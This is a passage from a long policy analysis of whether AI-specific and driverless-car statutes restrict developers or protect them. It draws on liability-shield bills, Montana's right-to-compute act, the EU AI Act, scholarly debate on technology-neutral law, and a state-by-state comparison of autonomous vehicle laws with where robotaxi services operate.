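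*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) correctly states that the bill does not create blanket immunity and that professionals keep their duty to check what an AI tells them. But a patient could still go uncompensated. The bill's definition of "error" includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. If a reasonably careful doctor missed such an error, the patient would have no negligence claim against the doctor and no claim against the developer.

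The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but that date passed without a vote. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

California's SB 813 became law only after legislators removed its liability shield. The original bill was close to Ball's proposal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, its certification would have been a defense to any claim except intentional misconduct. The attorney general could not have altered a certifier's plan. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

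Committee staff objected that immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause and gives companies less reason to take care. Plaintiffs' groups opposed the bill, and so did business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, though one might have expected its members to want the protection.

Legislators then weakened the shield in stages. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in Colorado's act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no liability protection in the bill as of July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that September.

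The enacted text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs a state agency to set criteria for designating expert AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. If a developer is sued, an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court would probably have let a developer introduce such an audit anyway, so the clause adds little. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the final bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it because it would create a separate California auditing regime.

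### Proposed shields and enacted ones

None of these three bills has given developers the protection it originally offered. Three prominent bills are a small sample, but the shields legislatures have enacted suggest the same pattern.

Florida's 2012 clause protects carmakers from claims over conversions done by someone else. As Lyons described it, the presumption in Colorado's act helped organizations only against a duty that the act itself had created. Similarly, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, lets a company avoid the act's penalties if it discovers its own violation, for instance through adversarial testing.

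| Statute or bill | What the shield covers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida's 2012 driverless car act | Defects caused by another company's conversion | Enacted |
| Colorado's AI discrimination act | The act's own duty of care | Enacted |
| Texas's general AI act | The act's own penalties | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Negligence and product claims over catastrophes | Not enacted |
| Federal RISE Act | Claims over errors in professional use | Not enacted |
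| California SB 813 | Injury and property claims over certified AI | Enacted without the shield |

The enacted shields are either narrow or soften a restriction in the same statute. A broad shield against lawsuits under general law would protect developers much more, but legislators have so far been unwilling to enact one. California has moved the other way. Under its AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that "the AI autonomously caused the harm", in the words of a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

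Liability shields have fared worse than their opponents sometimes suggest, partly because that opposition has been effective. The view that AI statutes mainly protect developers therefore has to rest mostly on other clauses, such as those that grant permission or limit what regulators can do.

### Montana's right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" act, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). MultiState was tracking 986 AI-related bills that session.

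The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) limits government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Where such restrictions infringe on fundamental rights to property and free expression, they must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply nearly the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. Most economic regulation only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. A Montana agency or city that wanted to limit AI training would therefore have to prove far more than it would for an ordinary business rule.

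Montana's act protects developers from future rules without changing what they may do today. Companies could already buy chips and train models in the state, and developers remain liable for any harm their models cause.

The Montana act's protection has limits even against regulators. The right covers only "lawful purposes", so a later law that forbids a use may also take that use outside the act. Because the act is an ordinary statute, a future legislature can repeal it or pass a law that conflicts with it. To give the right a firmer basis, the legislature found that the state constitution's protections for property and expression already include it, but that finding would bind later legislators only if Montana's courts agreed. The definition of a compelling interest may also be fairly broad. BillTrack50 (2025), a bill tracker, mentions public safety, fraud and the protection of minors from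 harmful synthetic content.

The bill's title, as listed in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), also refers to shutdowns of critical infrastructure that AI controls, so the bill was not purely protective either.

### The EU AI Act as a ceiling

The EU's AI Act is the best-known restrictive AI statute. It bans some uses, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But it may also protect developers from stricter national laws.

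Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument about the European Commission's original proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The proposal aimed at full harmonization, which bars member states from adding stricter rules on the matters an EU law covers. Its definition of AI was broad, but nearly all its duties applied to high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Act might therefore require almost nothing of most AI systems while stopping national legislatures from regulating them.

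The final EU AI Act partly supports this reading. Its first recital, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the law, says the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorizes them to. Italy's 2025 AI law states that it adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act.

Member states may still pass stricter laws on police use of live facial recognition and give workers more protection when employers use AI. EU data protection and consumer law also continue to apply in full. The dispute over everything else depends on whether the Act covers a matter that it defines as AI but imposes no duties on. If courts decide that it does, the Act will set the maximum as well as the minimum requirements for a very large number of ordinary products.

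The Act also grants one permission directly. EU data protection law prohibits companies from processing especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. This makes it hard for a company to check whether its hiring software treats ethnic groups differently, because it may not know which applicants belong to which group.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. The provider must also control access, keep the data from third parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was needed. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act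 in 2026, was to move this permission into a new article. The proposal would have extended it to other AI systems and models, and to the organizations that deploy them.

Under Recital 63 of the EU AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU law or compatible national law, such as rules on data protection or polygraphs. The recital adds that the Act is not a legal basis for processing personal data unless a provision specifically makes it one, as Article 10(5) does. An employer whose hiring software meets every requirement for high-risk systems can still break discrimination or data protection law by using it.

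## The view that drafting decides, and the debate over technology-specific law

The EU AI Act both restricts developers and protects them, so it fits neither of these views neatly. People who hold the third view, that a statute's effect depends on how it is drafted, think such a mixture is normal.

Their view draws on a thirty-year argument among lawyers over whether a new technology needs its own law. Most of those lawyers asked what legislatures should do, rather than how much freedom developers end up with. But their examples show how both general and specific rules can permit or forbid things no legislator had in mind.

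### The law of the horse

At a 1996 University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook doubted that there was such a subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he compared it to a law school course on horses. Courts have decided many cases about people who sell horses, race them, get kicked by them or take them to the vet. But a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or injuries, and even a future horse trader would do better to study the general subjects.

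Easterbrook was partly complaining about law schools, but he also advised legislators to mostly do nothing and let people make their own arrangements. He said that lawyers' beliefs about computers were probably false, and that his own knowledge would be out of date in five years, if not five months. Nobody had yet worked out how copyright should apply to photocopiers, so he saw little chance of designing good rules for a technology that was changing much faster.

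He did want Congress to clarify existing rights that the internet had made unclear, and he favored giving authors control over electronic transmission of their work. He reasoned that legislators, under pressure from interest groups, would often give a right to the wrong people, so they should choose the version that is easiest to undo. Authors who hold the right can still let everyone copy for free, but if they lacked it, they would need a contract with each reader to get it back. So even the best-known opponent of technology-specific law thought some drafts were much safer than others.

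Easterbrook also suggested that computer files could carry their own copying instructions, which software would read and obey, paying the author where necessary. De Conca (2025), in *The Law of the European Horse*, calls Easterbrook's technical solutions outdated and naive, and notes that he had himself warned against this sort of prediction. The criticism is a little harsh, since European website owners now use machine-readable notices to reserve their rights against text and data mining, though the notices don't collect payment.

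Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), arguing that general rules often depend on facts that nobody thought to write down. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. A website gets the same request from a child as from an adult, so the same ban would achieve much less there. A shopper would also notice an employee following them and timing how long they looked at each item, and could leave. Websites can track visitors this way without being noticed, which makes a law that relies on people's consent much weaker.

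Lessig's explanation was that four things constrain behavior: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning how the physical world or a piece of software is built. Legislators have little reason to forbid conduct that architecture already prevents. When a new technology removes the obstacle, the conduct may be lawful only because nobody needed to ban it.

This makes it harder to measure what a statute does. If a legislature requires websites to check their visitors' ages, the duty is new, but it restores a limit that shops already worked under. Similarly, police in San Bruno could not ticket the driverless Waymo for its U-turn, though the traffic code still forbade it. When Texas made the company answerable for such tickets, it imposed a new liability on paper but kept the old rule working in practice. Developers and legislators could fairly disagree about whether this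 was a restriction or no change at all.

### Neutral rules with hidden assumptions

Many legislators try to avoid these problems by writing technology-neutral rules, which describe conduct or effects without naming a device. Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued against this habit in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He thought lawyers across the political spectrum had come to treat neutrality as a principle when it was only a choice, and often a bad one in laws on government surveillance.

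One of his examples is the US law on pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone dials. Congress originally defined them by reference to a telephone line. In 2001 it replaced that wording with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which is broad enough to cover internet traffic. Such neutral wording also determines how the law treats technologies that nobody has invented yet.

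The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 shows why officials wanted neutral wording. Under the usual reading, an agency seeking to listen to a foreigner abroad faced serious legal hurdles if the call went by fiber-optic cable and almost none if it went by satellite. From at least 2006, officials pressed Congress to remove the distinction. Congress did so in 2007, in a temporary act that expired after six months, and again in 2008. The same low standard now applies however the call travels.

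Ohm accepted that specific rules become outdated but saw this as an advantage. Under what he called a "technology sunset," officials have to go back to Congress when the technology changes, and Congress gets another chance to debate what they are doing. Whether this works depends on whether the activity is prohibited by default. An agency that may intercept messages only under a listed exception must ask for a new exception when the old one stops being useful. A software company needs no exception to build a product, so when a restriction on it becomes outdated, the company is free of it and the public has to ask for a new restriction.

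The best argument for neutrality is that specific rules treat similar conduct differently. The Wiretap Act generally prohibits interception but is more lenient about some kinds of radio. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that this leniency did not cover Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from home Wi-Fi networks. ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank, objected that wireless cards and CB sets both use radio receivers, and that intercepting Wi-Fi had become about as easy as intercepting CB once was. But unlike CB users, people who send email from home do not expect strangers to listen. Ohm's general answer was that neutral laws often treat technologies alike when it would be better to treat them differently.

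Copyright is a longer test of neutral drafting. The 1976 Copyright Act protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", so that Congress would not have to amend it for each invention. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), Brad Greenberg found that Congress had revised the law many times anyway and that copyright had treated equivalent technologies inconsistently. He also thought neutrality favored established companies. A broadly written right applies to a new technology as soon as it is invented, so the inventor may start out as an infringer even if no legislator would have wanted that.

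Greenberg proposed that Congress write rules for known categories of technology and leave courts and an agency to decide how the law applies to new ones. In the meantime, the developer of a new technology would get a compulsory license, which allows the use of a work without its owner's consent for a set fee. Under such a scheme, American AI companies could have trained on copyrighted books without fear of an injunction, but they might have had to pay for copying that a judge would have found to be fair use and therefore free.

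Linford (2016) agreed with much of this in *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, but blamed some of the errors on judges who did not follow the neutral approach. Either way, the neutral text did not settle in advance what developers could do.

### Specific rules that go stale

Rules that name a technology have the opposite weakness, because companies can avoid them by switching to another technology. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) give the example of European legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA, a method of inserting chosen genes. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the legislation targeted.

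The AI equivalent is the compute threshold, such as the 10^26 training operations that bring a developer under California's SB 53. Regulators can check this number fairly easily, but it is a weak proxy for danger. A small model can spread misinformation, and a harmless climate model may need a great deal of compute. The threshold also becomes outdated. If ordinary models start to use more compute, the statute will cover developers that legislators never meant to include. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, the statute will no longer cover them.

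Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas worry most about thresholds that capture too many models. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), they predict that rules written for extreme cases will eventually apply to normal ones. SB 53's separate revenue threshold for the more expensive duties partly protects against this.

Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganize around a new law and some then have reasons to defend it. Their example is a California flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals, whose harm to health became clear only later. Permissive laws should be sticky too, since a company that had invested in reliance on a liability shield would fight hard to keep it.

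They suggest three ways to make statutes easier to correct. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as the regulator having staff who can evaluate what companies submit. A review clause requires someone to check whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. A sunset clause makes legislators reconsider a law but doesn't ensure that they change it. Congress let its 2007 surveillance act expire and then passed another that did much the same.

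A specific rule can also become outdated while the name of the technology stays the same. Wang and colleagues point out that legislators designed many AI rules for predictive systems, which do one task, such as ranking job applicants. An auditor can test such a system on data held back from training, with known answers. A general model has no single task to test, and its behavior changes with its instructions and any further training. An audit requirement that is reasonable for a predictive system may therefore reveal little about a general model.

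Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should usually target uses and consequences. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only if technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare catastrophic AI risk to nuclear safety, where acting only after an accident would be too late.

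The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended use, and the Commission described the proposal as future-proof. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made clear that this approach assumed each system had an intended use. France, Germany and Italy opposed separate rules for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology as such.

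The final Act includes such rules anyway. Providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and a summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, and providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce risks and report incidents. By restricting developers, these technology-specific rules filled a gap that neutral drafting had left and made the Act better able to deal with later systems.

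The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new act of the EU legislature. This makes the rule less likely to become outdated and lets officials, rather than elected legislators, decide how many developers face the heavier duties. Their power has limits. For instance, the Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list only within the areas the list already covers.

### Is AI another horse?

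Dickinson (2026) makes the fullest recent case for Easterbrook's side in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, and he traces this pattern through the printing press, comic books, elevators and video games. He thinks early statutes tend to fail because legislators cannot know enough about how a technology will develop, the largest companies have the most influence over the text, and agencies find it slow and risky to update their rules.

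He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Large platforms can absorb the costs of compliance more easily. This is good evidence that a statute can unintentionally favor big companies. But the law is about social media, and legislators could have exempted small platforms, as California did for the heavier duties in SB 53.

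Dickinson and Frazier would rely on courts instead. If a chatbot defames someone, judges can ask, as they already do with newspapers, whether the company was at fault for releasing a false and damaging statement. If an autonomous machine injures someone, they can ask whether its design was defective or its operator careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have known beforehand.

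Dickinson and Frazier therefore disagree with Dean Ball, who wants a statute to limit such lawsuits, although all three worry about heavy-handed regulation. Dickinson and Frazier welcome courts' gradual approach and accept that a company should be liable for designing a language model defectively. Under their system, a developer would have fewer rules to follow in advance but more uncertainty about what it might have to pay for later. So people who want to let AI companies innovate freely can reasonably disagree about whether a statute would help.

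The American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) takes the case for neutrality further, arguing that there should be no AI regulation as such, partly because nobody can define AI. It challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from Colorado's definition, which covers machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. A light switch doesn't obviously infer anything, but the definition is broad. However, the Colorado act's main duties applied only to AI used in important decisions, so the broad definition restricted few people.

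On the other side, Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue against Easterbrook that general principles are not enough, because AI is opaque and autonomous and poses systemic risks. They want technology-specific governance that adapts as risks change. Their comparison of four jurisdictions is more useful here than their recommendation. They describe the EU as precautionary, the United States as relying on market oversight, Britain as flexible and China as emphasizing state control. Given such different approaches, these governments' AI statutes are unlikely to all narrow, or all expand, what developers may lawfully do.

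### Who has to ask for a change

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, try to move the debate away from whether a technology is special by starting with the kind of legal uncertainty it creates. It may be unclear whether a rule applies, whether the rule still achieves its purpose, or which institution should decide. Waymo's plans for Minneapolis raise all three. Lawyers can disagree about whether a company counts as a driver, traffic tickets may not work without a human to receive them, and the city and the state may both want to set the rules.

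Legislators and judges can then extend existing law by analogy, make new law, or rethink the regulatory system as a whole. Crootof and Ard warn that analogies can become entrenched, so officials should keep checking whether they still fit. For example, treating Waymo as a "driver" may work well for speeding tickets but badly for rules about eyesight tests.

Before choosing among these responses, officials need a default while the law is uncertain. They can allow the new conduct until someone shows that it needs a rule, or hold it back until someone shows that it is safe. Crootof and Ard emphasize that this choice determines who has to work for a change in the law. Under a permissive default, the people harmed by a technology must seek the change, and they may be scattered and poorly organized. The companies that profit from the technology must seek it under a precautionary default. A few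 large companies can usually organize more easily than thousands of strangers, so a mistaken restriction on them may well be corrected sooner than a mistaken permission.

### What to read in a statute

The third view is that the label "AI-specific" predicts little about a statute's effect on developers, while four features of its text predict a lot: its default rule, its shields, the clauses that displace other law, and its enforcement provisions. Statutes and bills about AI and driverless cars differ widely on all four.

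| Feature | Drafted to restrict developers | Drafted to free or protect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default rule | California forbids driverless deployment until an agency approves it | The Minnesota bill that Waymo supported would have allowed it on stated conditions |
| Shields | California's AB 316 removes a defense that AI companies might have used | Illinois SB 3444 would have blocked many negligence claims over catastrophes |
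| Displacement of other law | SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties in place | Texas bars cities from regulating automated vehicles |
| Enforcement | California ordered Waymo off freeways over an "imminent hazard" | Texas must give a company notice and time to fix a safety problem before suspending it |

These features have to be read together and against the baseline. Even a strict duty may have little effect if the regulator has no staff to enforce it.

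The label "AI-specific" also leaves out important laws, such as the European exception for text and data mining, which gives AI developers a permission that few AI statutes match.

### The political objection

Someone who holds either of the other views could accept all this and reply that voters, companies and campaign groups make some drafts far more likely than others. If nearly every AI statute that can pass contains new duties and no broad shield, AI-specific statutes will usually restrict developers, even though a legislature could in theory write something else.

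Recent statutes on frontier AI support this objection. California, New York and Illinois all imposed new duties on large developers, while the broad shields proposed in Illinois, California and Congress have not become law. Dickinson and Frazier similarly think legislators rarely adopt sunset and review clauses because elections reward visible action more than patient revision.

The objection is right that politics narrows the range of likely statutes. But the prediction works for these three states because "a safety law for frontier developers" already describes much of what is in the statute. "A law about AI" is too broad to predict a statute's contents. Montana passed its right to compute act in the same year that California passed SB 53, and Montana's act restricts the government rather than developers.

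Political pressure also leaves the text of a law open to substantial change. New York's legislators removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models about three months after the governor signed it, and California's SB 813 lost its liability shield before it became law. A company that relied on a general sense of the politics would have missed the changes that mattered most to it.

The third view is much less helpful before a bill exists, because there are no clauses to read. A company planning several years ahead has to guess what the clauses will be, which requires knowing who is lobbying, what other states have passed and how legislators responded the last time someone asked for a legal shield.

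## Driverless car laws across the fifty states, and where the cars run

The fifty state legislatures have responded very differently to driverless cars. If AI-specific statutes mainly restrict developers, companies should find it easiest to operate in states without one. If the statutes mainly permit and protect, the cars should be running in states that have one. If the effect depends on how a statute is written, its terms should matter more than whether a state has one.

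### What each state allows

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, lists state laws, regulations and policies on highly automated vehicles, which it defines as Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a human to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human help within a limited area, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. The July 2026 entries in IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) sort the states as follows.

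| What the state allows | Number | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment in general | 25 | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia |
| Deployment for one narrow use | 2 | Louisiana (commercial trucks), Virginia (a pilot of trucks that carry crash cushions behind road crews) |
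| Testing of any automated vehicle, deployment of on-demand ride networks | 1 | Michigan |
| Testing only | 8 | Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Vermont, Washington (also Washington, DC) |
| No specific law | 14 | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

In 21 of the 25 states that allow deployment in general, a Level 4 or 5 car needs no licensed driver aboard. Arkansas requires one for the first six months, and Kansas requires one for the first 12 months in most cases. The entries for Colorado and Montana do not settle whether one is required.

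Among the states that allow only testing, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont require a licensed driver in the car, which rules out a driverless taxi service. Maine, Ohio and Washington let companies test without a licensed driver in the car.

Other lists differ slightly from this one. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* put the number of states allowing full deployment at 26 in April 2026. IIHS's total of 27 also falls to 26 without Virginia's pilot, though the two lists may differ in other ways.

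The larger disagreement is over the 14 states with no specific law. Tenley Smith's report for Connecticut's legislature, *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026), classes Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota and Oregon as testing states. A Connecticut statute requires companies to carry $5 million of liability coverage. Illinois and Minnesota rely on governors' executive orders, and Oregon has a voluntary form for companies to notify the state of their tests. IIHS counts Massachusetts and Ohio as testing states even though they too rely on executive orders, so treating Illinois and Minnesota differently seems inconsistent. Moving all four states to the testing group would give 12 testing-only states and 10 with no specific law.

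New Jersey is harder to classify. IIHS lists no law specific to driverless cars there, and Tenley Smith reports that legislators are still considering a bill to allow testing and operation. But Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*, a map of the company's service, groups New Jersey with New York and Massachusetts as states that require a human safety operator behind the wheel. Vital City may be counting general traffic law that someone has read as requiring a human driver, which is the same problem Minnesota has.

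Wisconsin has no law specific to autonomous vehicles and will register one like any other car, but its transportation department has issued guidance reading the old code to require a driver in physical control at all times. Bryant Walker Smith said legality could depend on this kind of official interpretation.

Some states with no rule on driverless operation have passed related laws. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, which surveyed the states in late 2024, Illinois prevents its cities from banning autonomous vehicles but does not otherwise regulate them. Six of the 14 states also had laws on platooning, in which trucks follow one another at electronically coordinated speeds. The Illinois statute does not fit neatly with the view that AI-specific statutes restrict developers, because it protects them from city bans without imposing requirements on them or clearly permitting them to operate.

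### The usual conditions

States that allow driverless deployment tend to have similar requirements. In FBT Gibbons's survey, 22 states required the vehicle to be capable of obeying traffic law. Twenty required it to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the driving system failed, and 19 required a manufacturer's label certifying that the vehicle met federal safety standards. Some of the survey's entries are out of date. Texas, for example, added a safe-stop requirement in 2025.

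These conditions add little to general law. Traffic law and federal certification already apply to ordinary cars. The safe-stop rule is a new duty, but even without it, a company would be reckless to run a driverless taxi that could not stop safely.

Insurance rules vary more. In about half of the 25 states, ordinary car insurance is enough, at least for deployment. In Texas that means $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $25,000 for property damage. California requires at least $5 million. The testing-only states are usually stricter than the states that allow full service. Six of the eight, and Washington, DC, require $5 million or more. Massachusetts asks testers for a $10 million umbrella policy on top of their other coverage. A company can therefore need far more insurance to test a car with a human at the wheel in Massachusetts than to carry passengers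 in a driverless car in Texas.

Twelve states had also exempted automated vehicles from equipment rules meant to help a human driver, or from other laws that could sensibly apply only to humans. These exemptions matter to companies that want to build cars without steering wheels or pedals, but federal safety standards still apply. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reports that the Trump administration is rewriting those standards for cars without manual controls.

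Pennsylvania requires operators to give a municipality 10 days' notice before they start, and six states require a plan explaining to police how to deal with the vehicle. FBT Gibbons warns manufacturers that no single state is strictest on every point, so a company cannot satisfy all of them by designing for one. The burden of these laws therefore comes partly from having to comply with 25 of them.

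The typical deployment statute allows driverless cars and sets fairly light conditions. California is unusual in requiring a permit, but it has had a lot of influence on how people think about these laws because so many of the cars are there.

### Where the public can ride with no driver

Waymo has by far the largest driverless service. By July 2026 it was operating in 11 cities: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco (Quartz, 2026). It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). In late October it was also carrying some riders in Las Vegas, its 15th city, including to the airport, but had not opened the service there to everyone.

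Press counts of where Waymo operates vary with the method. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives 15 cities in November, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas.

Tesla runs cars with no safety monitor in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese report on the Fort Worth launch. In September, The Texas Tribune (2026) put the unsupervised fleet at just over 200 cars, citing a monitoring site.

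Amazon's Zoox began offering free public rides on parts of the Las Vegas Strip in 2025 (Hoodline, 2025). By July 2026 it was preparing to open to the public in Austin and Miami (Alvarez, 2026). Motional also carries passengers in Las Vegas through Uber's app, but Major (2026) called this a supervised phase, so it does not count as driverless.

In June 2026 Waymo published a list of 30 US cities that it serves or hopes to serve. Half of them had no driverless public service by the end of October. The table sorts all 30, and Tesla's cities, by the type of law in IIHS's list.

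| Type of state law | Waymo service | Tesla service with no monitor | On Waymo's list but not yet served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment in general | 15 cities in 8 states | 7 cities in Texas and Florida | Charlotte, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Sacramento |
| Deployment for one narrow use | None | None | New Orleans |
| Michigan's mixed law | None | None | Detroit |
| Testing only | None | None | Baltimore, Boston, New York, Seattle, Washington, DC |
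| No specific law | None | None | Chicago, Minneapolis, Portland, St. Louis |

Neither Waymo nor Tesla carries the public without a driver in any state that lacks a specific law on driverless cars. If having no such law gave companies the most freedom, one would expect at least one of them to have started service in one of those states by now, especially since Chicago, which is in one of them, is a much larger market than Nashville or Tampa.

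The broad count of 27 states can mislead. It includes Louisiana as a deployment state, but Louisiana's law covers commercial trucks, so a company that wants to run driverless taxis in New Orleans is in much the same position as one in Minneapolis.

A permissive statute is not enough to bring the cars, either. Of the 25 states that allow deployment in general, 17 have no Waymo or Tesla service. Many of these, such as the Dakotas and West Virginia, have no very large city. Pennsylvania and North Carolina do, and Waymo has listed three of their cities but has not opened in any.

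The terms of a state's law also seem to affect which companies run driverless cars there. In California, Waymo runs driverless cars in three cities, while Tesla's Bay Area service still needed a safety driver in April 2026, according to Mahoning Matters' *Tesla Adds Two Unsupervised Robotaxi Cities as It Pushes Beyond EVs*. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. This is some evidence that a statute's effect depends on how it is drafted, since California and Florida both count as deployment states but only Florida has let a newer competitor drop its safety drivers quickly.

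### Test cars in Minneapolis and Portland

Companies do test cars with a person at the wheel in states that have no specific law on automated vehicles. Minnesota's transportation department told CBS News that state law "neither prohibits nor specifically authorizes" testing automated vehicles on the streets. Waymo considered that enough to start in Minneapolis, but MPR News reported that it kept drivers aboard, partly because of the legal gray area.

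Two local services in Minnesota have been just as careful. The goMARTI shuttle has tested self-driving vehicles in the north of the state for three years, and SouthWest Transit uses vehicles that can drive themselves in the Minneapolis suburbs. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Waymo Brings Self-Driving Cars to Minneapolis* (2025) reported that both keep human drivers.

Waymo began driving its cars manually in Portland on April 28, 2026, to learn the streets. The company wrote that it was working with state and city officials "to create a regulatory path to deployment" (Waymo (2026)), which suggests it thought no adequate path existed. A state bill had already died in committee that year. According to OPB (2026), the city says Waymo will need a permit before it operates driverless cars there, and the city's transportation bureau has been updating its rules for months. Oregon, unlike Texas,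 has therefore left much of the decision to a city.

New York, by contrast, has a specific law, which allows testing only with approval. The state let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers in New York City, but the permits expired on March 31, 2026, and Vital City describes the city as "tested, then halted". For a company that only wants to test with someone in the driver's seat, Minnesota's lack of a specific law has been more useful than New York's statute.

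The restrictive view therefore describes supervised testing quite well, since a statute on testing mostly adds approval and insurance requirements. But the companies behave as if they need a statute to offer driverless service.

### Bills that failed in 2026

In 2026, autonomous vehicle bills failed in Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Axios. Alaska also considered a bill to allow autonomous vehicles to operate under certain conditions.

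Unions were a large part of the reason the push to legalize driverless cars stalled in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reported in May that labor groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had blocked bills that would have benefited developers in at least eight states that year, including Maryland, New York, Oregon and Virginia. A Teamsters spokesperson said the union would block "any dangerous AV bills" that did not require human operators and allow local communities to set their own rules.

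Driverless car companies do not all want the same law, either. Uber, which has its own plans for autonomous vehicles, doesn't want Waymo to get too far ahead. According to Axios, it is pushing for laws that would require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. It is unclear how much this lobbying contributed to any particular failure. A New Jersey bill would require automated vehicles to use cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only service. A law that combined that rule with permission to operate would let in some companies but not Tesla.

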